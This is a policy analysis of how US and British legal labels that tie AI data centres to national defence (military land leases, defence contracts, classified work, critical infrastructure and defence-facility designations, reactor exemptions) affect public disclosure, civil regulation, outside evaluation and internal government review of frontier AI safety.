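# How treating AI compute as defence infrastructure affects safety oversight and outside evaluation

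## Frontier compute and the four checks on AI safety

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time, trained with very large amounts of computation. Frontier compute is the chips, data centres and power supply used to train them. Governments now treat some of it as part of national defence. They lease military land for data centres, sign defence contracts with the companies that run them, or classify the work done there. Any legal or contractual link of this kind gives compute defence status.

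People outside an AI company have four main ways to check whether its models are safe. They can read what the company publishes, rely on a civil regulator, have independent experts test the models, or leave the matter to reviewers inside government. The question is whether each kind of defence status weakens, strengthens or does not affect each of these checks.

### Training runs and the buildings that hold them

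A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer's software feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later rounds reward the model for good answers or finished tasks. Nearly all of this is arithmetic, so the usual measure of a training run is the number of operations it takes.

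Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest training run in its records, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI sees little economic reason for one to exceed about nine months, because chips and methods improve so fast that a rival who started later would catch up.

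The chips have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. One standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. A big AI data centre holds thousands of these cabinets. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that building at this scale costs around $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

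A single data centre can train many models, its operator can divide it among several customers, and its owner may not be its user. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of late 2025 could have completed more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's 2023 model) in a month. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

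*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) repeats four standard reasons for governing AI through compute from earlier work by Sastry and colleagues: a few owners hold most of it, outsiders can detect it, they can count it, and a supplier can withhold it. A defence ministry would presumably find the same four properties attractive.

### Why a chatbot and a military planner can share a chip

Once training ends, the developer runs the finished model to answer requests, a process called inference. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for inference. During inference, chips convert a request into numbers and multiply them by the model's weights to produce the next word of the answer. They do the same kind of calculation for civilian requests, such as a holiday itinerary, and military ones, such as a convoy schedule.

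The Pentagon's purchases show how little separates commercial and military AI. On August 31, 2026, it added a version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for more than 3 million personnel. The department described it as a "familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Commercial models also run on classified networks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all the work on Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies. Maven users switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. A customer can make such a switch only because these are general products with many uses besides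 military work.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in means of enforcing rules, gives reason to doubt that the hardware itself could sort civilian from military work. It points out that a chip can hardly establish that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs. Whether a computation counts as military therefore depends on facts outside the chip, such as who sent the request, under what agreement, and with whose data.

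### What each check needs in order to work

Public disclosure depends on someone having a duty or motive to publish, and on the published document still containing substantive information. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places this duty on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish its methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact these documents to protect national security, among other reasons. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The statute also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government"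 from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply fully without publishing anything about the dangers of a lawful military use.

Even with a full set of documents, the reader still has to trust the company to be honest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because tobacco companies stressed uncertainty in public while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. The report describes transparency as necessary but insufficient, and calls for independent verification as well.

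Civil regulation needs regulatory reach, meaning legal power over an activity and the practical ability to inspect it. For example, the US Clean Air Act imposes major permitting requirements on a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators big enough for a gigawatt-scale data centre could emit that much in a few hours. Enforcing that limit requires jurisdiction over the generators and physical access to them. Both are in doubt on military land. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) warns that local leaders may be powerless to stop data centres on bases.

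SB 53 instead works through obligations on the developer. The company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a regulator can know much that the public does not. This is one reason to treat regulation and disclosure as separate checks.

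Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for the developer test its models or examine its safety practices. They need access to the model, often to much else, and freedom to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most such assessments still relied on public information and public products. Evaluators can rarely use these to establish the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened a bad result. Developers who give evaluators more access usually do so through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what is published. For sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a full report to the company's board and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Commercial secrecy alone already made outside evaluation difficult,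 without any added military secrecy.

The reviewers inside government are inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own departments; national auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office; and legislative committees. They need both security clearances and a mandate that covers the activity. A defence inspector general can follow the department's money and programmes into a contractor's work, but has no general brief to examine the same contractor's consumer chatbot. Even within that mandate, the US Inspector General Act allows the Secretary of Defense to block some of the Pentagon inspector general's audits on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive notice. Reviewers also depend on records, and a cloud provider may hold the only ones. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes this as a single source of truth that the state cannot verify.

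The checks also support one another. Epoch AI's public database of data centres draws on satellite images and on permit documents that civil authorities require. If a site no longer went through civil permitting, the public would lose part of this evidence, even if no documents were classified.

### Five things that can carry defence status

"Military data centre" is a loose phrase, because military status can apply to the site, the power supply, the contract, the information or the model. An invented example helps to distinguish these. Cedar Flat is a private data centre with four halls, all rented by one AI developer that counts as large under California's law. The developer trains its next model in two halls and runs a public chatbot from the other two. The county controls the land use, the developer publishes its risk summaries, and outside evaluators test the model over a network connection.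 A defence inspector general has no reason to look into the site.

Suppose first that Cedar Flat's owner had built it on an Army base. This could happen. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that in November 2026 the US Army offered companies 25-year leases on nine bases. The Army prefers power plants with commercial data centres beside them, will consider power plants alone, and will reject proposals for data centres alone. The county might lose its say over the land at Cedar Flat, but the chatbot would have the same users. The developer would still owe California its reports, because SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model, wherever the chips are. The evaluators would still not need to enter the site.

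Now move Cedar Flat back to private land, across the road from the base, with its own gas turbines and a promise to supply the Army in an emergency. The Army's offer contains a promise of this sort. Developers must generate their own electricity and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Here the turbines matter to defence and the computing halls do not. An air regulator who wanted to restrict the turbines could find the Army arguing the other side. Somebody testing the chatbot for dangerous behaviour would notice no difference at all. (American law also has a designation for defence sites that are vulnerable to losing outside electricity, but it attaches to the site that needs the power.)

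A developer can sign a defence contract without any change to a site's land or wiring. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and much of the detail became public only after The Intercept sued for the paperwork. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the more than 400 pages the suit produced, many of them heavily redacted. If the Pentagon took over one hall at Cedar Flat for unclassified logistics work, its inspector general would have a reason to examine that hall, which is more government review than the building had before. The other three halls would stay under the old rules. The contract could also strengthen outside evaluation if the Pentagon wrote testing into it. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with especially strong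 ones for health and defence. But the contract could equally forbid the developer to discuss the work.

Next the Pentagon moves secret work into its hall. The requests, the answers and any test results that draw on them become classified, though the buildings, chips and weights can stay the same. GenAI.mil is just short of this stage, since its versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Classification would hide what the hall was for, but not Cedar Flat itself, because chillers of that size show up in satellite photographs. Even in an ordinary commercial data centre, outsiders are often unsure who uses the compute. Evaluators without clearances could still test the same model next door, but they could not see what officers asked of the model in the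 Pentagon's hall or which other systems it was connected to.

Finally, the defence status can belong to the model. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, but the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract documents quoted in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). If Cedar Flat's developer retrained a copy of its model that way, even a thorough evaluators' report on the public chatbot would no longer describe the military version. Because the copy is a file, the developer could move it to any data centre with the right security approval, including one on private land with no other tie to defence, and the evaluators' report still wouldn't cover it.

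## The labels that make a data centre part of national defence

American law has half a dozen labels for different officials to apply, rather than a single category of "military data centre", and Congress wrote most of them years before anyone trained a frontier model. The President can name an industry as critical infrastructure, the Energy Secretary designates critical defense facilities, and an agency that runs a computer system has to decide whether it counts as a national security system. The names are a poor guide to the legal effects. "Critical defense facility" sounds the most military but mainly concerns the electricity supply. Classifying a system as a "national security system", a term from federal information law, exempts it from a whole set of AI rules.

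### Critical infrastructure

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. The President sorts these assets into sectors, currently 16, and gives each a lead agency. The sectors include dams, hospitals and farming as well as the defence industry. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system of voluntary partnerships between them and the government.

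Companies in a critical infrastructure sector get help, often free of charge. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Much of this comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

The critical infrastructure label has a modest effect on public disclosure. Under a 2002 law, information about critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to Homeland Security can be exempt from public records requests, and nobody can use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit if the company made it in good faith. The law protects only the copy the government received, so a developer that California required to publish a risk summary would still have to publish it.

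Neither AI nor data centres have a critical infrastructure sector of their own. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), this leaves no federal agency responsible for analysing new risks to data centres or leading the national response to attacks on them. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in *The Invisible Backbone* that the President create an AI sector. It would include model developers, AI data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It would also cover model weights and the systems that developers use to evaluate their models.

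ARI builds its case on four tests that CISA proposed in 2021 for recognising a new sector. The tests are whether the assets serve a common function, whether disrupting them would be debilitating, whether existing rules manage the risks badly, and whether the sector would benefit from coordination. On disruption, ARI argues that a handful of companies build the models that everyone else builds on, so one compromised model could spread its faults through banks, power grids and government offices at the same time. ARI also lists threats it considers specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from someone else's model. Physical attack is also a concern, and CyberScoop points to Iranian drone attacks on Amazon-owned data centres.

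Designation would bring AI companies under a 2022 law that provides for companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The government would learn quickly about a theft of weights, but not necessarily about a model that had helped a tester plan a biological attack, because that involves no break-in. ARI also asks Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. This would increase government review, though it would need an act of Congress and would concern attacks on the data centre more than the behaviour of the models inside.

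Former officials who broadly agree with ARI's aim expect practical problems. Matt Hayden, a former senior infrastructure official at Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that he expected agencies to fight over the lead role, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have recently done more than CISA to shape AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk management centre, thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually receive the designation. But he warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work, so adding AI to the list would not settle how to protect it.

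A 2024 decision about space complicates ARI's case too. The Biden administration declined to make space a sector of its own because, officials said, space systems were already part of many different sectors. ARI uses a similar observation as its main argument for an AI sector, saying that AI is now used in all the others. ARI answers that space already had regulators with power over its core functions, while AI has none on the necessary scale. The case for designation therefore depends mostly on the gap in regulation, and a sector label alone would not create a regulator.

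CISA had taken a different view before ARI published. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, regards AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure, and said that the things AI needs to work, including data centres, are "probably critical". GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular assets whose loss would do the most harm. In March 2026 Andersen had also argued against sticking rigidly to lead-agency designations, according to CyberScoop. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA had chosen about 100 companies for such talks by November.

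In 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the old legal framework for confidential talks between government and infrastructure companies, according to Hayden and the Congressional Research Service. Homeland Security then launched a programme called ANCHOR-CI in July 2026, which Hayden says lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If CISA continues in this direction, data centres could get most of the practical benefits of sector status without having a new sector of their own.

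CISA's capacity to act as the lead agency is also in some doubt. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said it lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI security policy, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In September, CISA was seeking generalists instead of sector specialists, partly because of limited resources (Geller, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, 2026). The White House then left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

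In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Operators gained a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and better coordination with the emergency services. The announcement gave no regulator new powers, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would. It would bring most data centres of one megawatt or more under Britain's network security regulations, require operators to manage risks and report serious incidents, and give Ofcom, the civilian communications regulator, a supervisory role. These duties concern keeping data centres running and keeping intruders out. Ofcom would hear about a serious power failure during a training run, but would have no reason under these rules to ask what the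 finished model could do.

### Critical defense facilities and their electricity

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, deals with attacks on the electricity grid. Under this section, the Energy Secretary designates a site as a critical defense facility if it is critical to the defence of the United States and vulnerable to losing electricity from an external provider. The site must be in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia, but it does not have to belong to the military.

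The designation automatically makes electrical equipment that serves the site "defense critical electric infrastructure", unless the site's owner or operator owns or runs that equipment. The label would cover a utility's substation outside the fence, but not a gas turbine that the data centre company ran for itself.

These labels matter in what the law calls a grid security emergency, meaning an actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or direct physical attack that seriously affects the reliability of important electrical equipment. An ordinary power shortage does not qualify. The President must identify the emergency in writing before the Energy Secretary can order owners, operators or users of the equipment to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts at most 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President confirms in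 writing that the emergency, or the need for the measure, continues.

Suppose that Cedar Flat, the invented data centre, received the designation and a cyberattack then disabled the substations around it. The Energy Secretary could order the local utility to restore Cedar Flat's supply before that of other customers, and Cedar Flat's owner would have to pay the full extra cost. If obeying the order made the utility break a grid reliability standard, the breach would not count as a violation. The section also extends an older rule to these orders, which shields companies from environmental penalties when an emergency order forces them to break an environmental law. Neither protection requires a court to dismiss a claim of gross negligence. While the order was in force, a civil regulator would have less control over the power supply, but testing of the models would not change.

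Section 215A also limits what the public can learn about the grid. The Energy Secretary or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can mark information about critical parts of the high-voltage network as "critical electric infrastructure information". This exempts it from public records requests and bars state and local authorities from releasing it under their own disclosure laws. The restriction lasts five years unless officials renew it. They must separate out and release the harmless parts of a document where they can, and they cannot use the section to withhold anything from Congress or from the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office. A researcher estimating a data centre's size from its grid connection might lose access to a useful document. That could also happen at a purely commercial site, because the restriction depends on the importance of the grid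 equipment, not on whether it supplies a defence facility.

President Trump connected this law to AI in May 2025 with Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), which is mostly about nuclear reactors. Section 4(a) requires the Energy Secretary to "initiate the process" of designating AI data centres as critical defense facilities "where appropriate". It applies to data centres, or parts of them, that are at Energy Department sites or operate "in coordination with" those sites. The second category may include a commercial data centre hundreds of miles from a national laboratory, if the two work together.

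The order also treats all the electrical equipment that such a data centre needs, including nuclear and other power plants, as defense critical electric infrastructure. The statute's definition is narrower. It would cover a reactor beside the data centre if a separate power company owned it, but not if the data centre's owner did. An executive order cannot amend a statute, and section 4(a) applies only so far as existing law allows, so a reactor with the same owner as the data centre would probably stay outside the emergency powers. A data centre that generated all its own electricity might not be eligible for the designation at all, because it would not depend on an external provider.

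There seems to be no public record of the Energy Department designating an AI data centre as a critical defense facility, but it may have done so without an announcement, because section 215A does not require the Secretary to publish the list. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) names Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as sites where the department planned to invite private companies to build AI data centres and power plants. Selecting a site for development does not make the future data centre a critical defense facility. Even if the department designated a data centre, section 215A has no rules on AI models, their testing or the documents that developers publish about them.

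### Defense Production Act determinations

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President several ways to influence private industry. Section 303 lets the government support production of a material or technology through purchases, advance commitments to buy, and similar incentives. Before doing so, the President must normally determine that the item is essential to national defence, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that such support is the most practical way to get it.

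The Act defines national defence broadly, to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programmes. A determination about electrical transformers could therefore help a factory that supplies commercial data centres without giving those data centres new duties to the Pentagon. ARI's proposal mentions the Act for this sort of purpose, as a way for a lead agency to secure supplies and speed up construction.

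Other parts of the Act can affect safety more directly. The government can require companies to fill certain orders before those of other customers, and it can demand information from industry. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act to require developers of very large models to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. While it was in force, the Commerce Department could use a defence law to obtain safety information that it otherwise had no general right to see.

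### National security systems and classified facilities

The term "national security system" applies to a federal information system, whichever building houses it. A system run by an agency or its contractor qualifies if it involves intelligence, national security codes, command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, or if it is protected at all times by procedures for classified information. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll, logistics and personnel, do not count as mission-critical. In the Pentagon's hall at Cedar Flat, a tool that commanders used to direct troops would qualify, but unclassified logistics work on the same chips probably would not.

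Once a system is labelled a national security system, AI that an agency uses as a component of it is exempt from the White House budget office's main rules for AI use across federal agencies. Those rules, in the April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, single out "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before they deploy it, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use and ensure human oversight. People it harms should have a way to appeal.

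National security systems are also exempt from civilian computer security rules, including the mandatory standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and CISA's emergency directives. Defence and intelligence officials set the security requirements instead, through an interagency committee and the National Security Agency.

The Biden administration issued separate AI rules for these systems in October 2024. They banned some uses, including any that removed human control from a presidential decision to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses they required testing, risk assessments and human oversight, much as the civilian rules did. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those requirements if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The official deciding on a waiver therefore worked for the agency that wanted to use the system, and outsiders had little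 chance to learn the reasons. Pressure to move quickly could make waivers attractive. ARI quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Both sets of rules apply to agencies that use AI, not to the companies that train the models. California's disclosure law would therefore still cover the developer of a commercial model even if the Army built that model into a command system, but the public would lose information about how the Army uses it.

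"Classified facility" has no single legal definition. A company that wants classified work generally needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it is eligible to handle classified information. The rooms and computer systems where it does the work need their own approval. Cedar Flat could therefore have one secure hall beside three ordinary ones. Fire and labour inspectors might keep their legal powers over the secure hall but would need an escort or a clearance to enter. Classification law restricts what anyone who has seen the classified information may tell other people.

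### Commercial data centres on military land

In early 2026 the Army asked companies for proposals to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The leases would run for 50 years, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. They rely on an ordinary property statute that lets military departments lease land they are not using. For a lease longer than five years, the department has to find that the longer term will promote national defence or be in the public interest, so it can approve a 50-year lease without finding that the data centre helps national defence.

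In March the Army conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data centre company, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The companies would finance, build and run the data centres themselves, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The selection only opened exclusive negotiations over the final terms. The Army expected the first capacity at Fort Bliss in the 2027 fiscal year and at Dugway in 2029.

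The Army would rather receive rent in kind than in money. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that developers might pay by building infrastructure, supplying electricity or giving the Army access to computing power, and that they could sell the excess capacity to others. The rent must be worth at least the lease's fair market value. Suppose, with invented figures, that this value was $20 million a year and an hour on one AI chip cost $2. The rent would then buy around 1,100 chips running day and night. Training Grok 4 used the equivalent of about 100,000. The Army could negotiate for more, but a data centre on its land might still do almost all of its work for commercial customers.

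If the Army takes its rent in computing power, it becomes a user of the data centre as well as its landlord. Whether its share counts as a national security system depends on what the Army uses it for. A targeting system would count, but a payroll system would not. Either way, the label would not apply to a company training a chatbot in the next hall.

The Air Force chose a simpler arrangement in April 2026, when it offered 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska for cash rent at market value. If the Air Force only collects rent, it has no workload in the data centre, so the lease does not create a national security system. The sites cannot be critical defense facilities either, because section 215A does not extend to Alaska. A data centre on an active air base there could therefore have a weaker legal link to defence than a rented hall in a business park.

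Fort Bliss and Dugway are in states where section 215A applies. The instruction in Executive Order 14299 concerns data centres linked to Energy Department sites, so it does not cover a data centre on an Army base unless that data centre also works with such a site. The Energy Secretary could still designate a data centre on either base under the statute alone if it met both conditions. This seems easier to justify for a data centre used for military planning than for one that only provides a new substation as rent.

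In November 2026, the Army offered developers land on nine more bases, on the condition that their power plants be able to supply the base if the grid fails. If the Energy Secretary had designated such a base a critical defense facility, a developer's plant that supplied it would be defense critical electric infrastructure, because it would serve the base and the Army would neither own nor operate it. The data centre's own legal status would not change. In a grid security emergency, the Secretary could order the plant to supply the base before the computing halls. The Army would pay the extra cost, and a commercial training run might stop for days.

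Political language can make these projects sound more military than they are. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a White House order from July 2025, offers help with permits to "Qualifying Projects". A data centre can qualify if it protects national security, but also if its sponsor has committed $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical demand. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order also lets the Defense Secretary identify base land for projects that support the department's energy and infrastructure priorities. A large commercial data centre could therefore benefit from the order without doing any defence work.

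The leases give government reviewers something new to examine. The Pentagon's inspector general could ask whether the Army received computing power worth the rent it gave up, which is harder to check than a cash payment. The Army also requires bidders to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply chain security. These checks protect the Army's money and the site, but they don't test the models that a tenant trains there. The Army could try to negotiate such a test as a condition of the lease.

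### How the labels affect the four checks

| Label and who applies it | Public disclosure | Civil regulation | Outside evaluation | Review inside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure (President, by sector) | Protects some information that companies volunteer to the government | Few new duties in the US; Britain has proposed more | No direct change | More contact with CISA or another lead agency |
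| Critical defense facility (Energy Secretary) | No direct change for models | No direct change outside a grid emergency | No direct change | More attention to the site's power supply |
| Defense critical electric infrastructure (follows from the facility's designation) | Officials may withhold some grid details | Emergency orders can override some rules for 15 days at a time | No direct change | Congress and the Comptroller General keep their access to information |
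| Defense Production Act determination (President) | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change | Small change; the Act's separate information powers can add much more |
| National security system (the agency responsible) | Less information about the agency's use of AI | Civilian federal AI and computer security rules fall away | Requires the agency's permission for its own system | Defence and intelligence officials take over |
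| Classified facility (security officials) | Classified work disappears from view | Inspectors may need clearances or escorts | Evaluators of classified work need clearances | Reviewers need clearances |
| Lease of military land (military department) | No change to developers' duties to publish | Local powers over the site may weaken | No direct change | Reviewers can examine the rent and the lease |

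## Environmental review and reactor safety on federal land

A company that leases land from the Army or the Energy Department must still obey federal pollution law. Its gas turbines need a permit under the Clean Air Act, and the Clean Water Act limits what it can discharge. But the department that owns the land assesses the project's environmental effects itself before it grants the lease, and under orders that President Trump signed in May 2025, it may also approve a nuclear reactor to power the site. On private land, a commercial reactor normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent civil regulator.

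All these rules deal with the building and its power supply. An inspector could confirm that every turbine and reactor was working properly without learning whether a model running in the data centre could help someone make a biological weapon.

### How environmental review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. An agency can still approve a harmful project once it has done the study. Because the Act covers federal decisions, a privately funded data centre on private land may never need a review. Leasing federal land is a federal decision, so building the same data centre on a military base can trigger this review.

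The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) sets out the three levels of environmental review. An environmental impact statement is a detailed analysis of an action that would significantly affect the environment. An environmental assessment is a shorter public document explaining why the agency expects no significant effect, or why it needs the full statement. A categorical exclusion removes the need for either. The agency decides in advance that a category of actions normally has no significant effect, then checks that a particular project fits the category and that no extraordinary circumstances apply.

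The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers only effects closely linked to a change in the physical environment. The case concerned residents near Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant who feared the restart of its undamaged reactor. Under that ruling, an impact statement for a data centre would cover smoke, noise and polluted groundwater, but almost certainly not the chance that a model trained there will later help a hacker.

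Several orders from 2025 push agencies towards categorical exclusions. Section 7 of Executive Order 14299 (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Defense and Energy Secretaries to consult the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, about using their existing exclusions for reactors, borrowing other agencies' exclusions and writing new ones. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Secretary to "eliminate or expedite" the department's environmental reviews, partly by deciding which of its activities fall outside NEPA.

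The July 2025 White House order on permits extends this approach to data centres. Agencies had ten days to identify exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and the council was to coordinate new ones. The order also presumes that federal financial help below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. If a $10 billion data centre received a $4 billion federal loan, the loan alone would normally not require a review. The presumption does not mention leases, so a data centre on federal land would still need a review or an exclusion that fits. Other parts of the order also apply to private land. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must help speed up permits by changing its air, water and toxic waste rules, which could benefit a commercial data centre with no link to defence.

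The Energy Department created an exclusion for advanced reactors on February 2, 2026. It covers everything from siting to decommissioning, and one project can include several reactors. Before applying it, the department must determine that the design, fuel and operating plans sufficiently reduce the risk of harm outside the site, and that the operator can manage the waste legally. A project does not qualify if it would disturb existing contamination in a way that caused uncontrolled releases, or could significantly affect wetlands, endangered species or other sensitive resources.

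The department drew its evidence from earlier reviews of experimental and demonstration reactors. It argues that the same fuels and safety features would also limit the harm from reactors built to sell electricity. This is plausible for a small reactor, but a power reactor runs for years and builds up more radioactive material than a short experiment does. The exclusion requires the department to consider the amount of this material, so how well it addresses the difference depends largely on how strictly officials apply that requirement.

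The public had no say before the exclusion took effect. Until February 2025, agencies customarily asked for comments before they adopted an exclusion, but the council then rescinded the regulations behind that practice. The department invited comments even though its current procedures, quoted in the *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Written Record of Support* (Department of Energy, 2026), require only written evidence, consultation with the council and a public notice. When NIRS, a nuclear watchdog group, filed its *Comments regarding DOE categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors* (2026) on March 4, the exclusion had been in force for 30 days. The department posts online its decisions to use exclusions, so outsiders can at least find out which reactors have skipped the longer reviews.

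### Who approves a reactor

The NRC licenses reactors through a public process in which people whose interests a reactor may affect can ask for a hearing. States cannot regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so the main question on federal land is which federal body regulates it. The Atomic Energy Act exempts a reactor from NRC licensing if the Defense Department acquires it for military purposes, or if a company builds or runs it under contract with the Energy Department and on the department's account.

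Executive Order 14299 relies on these gaps. It requires the Army to start running a reactor on a domestic base by September 30, 2028, with the Army as the regulator. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) names five companies and their first bases: Fort Bragg, Fort Campbell, Fort Hood, Fort Benning and Fort Drum. The Army will pay the companies up to $2.2 billion in total as they reach technical milestones, and expects more than 20 microreactors across military bases. Contractors will own and operate the prototypes. The exemption applies more clearly to a reactor the Army buys than to one a contractor owns, and it would apply even less clearly to one built mainly for a commercial tenant.

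These reactors are unlikely to power the training of frontier models. A microreactor produces a few tens of megawatts at most, a small fraction of what a data centre like the one at New Carlisle needs. Even at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, where the Army has also sought commercial data centres, a microreactor would be better suited to keeping the base running in a blackout.

The Energy Department provisions deal more directly with AI. Section 4 of the order directs the Energy Secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors on the department's sites, including reactors that power AI infrastructure. The goal was to have the first one running within 30 months, or by November 2027. The department must also set aside at least 20 metric tons of uranium, more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, for private projects that it regulates.

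Executive Order 14301 makes the legal basis for this look less secure. The order claims Energy Department jurisdiction over advanced reactors that the department sufficiently controls and that "do not produce commercial electric power". A test reactor in Idaho fits that description, but a privately owned reactor that sells electricity to a commercial data centre seems not to, even on government land. Executive Order 14299 cannot by itself extend the department's jurisdiction to such a reactor, because an executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act. The department could try to bring the reactor under contract, but an opponent could argue in court that it still needed an NRC licence.

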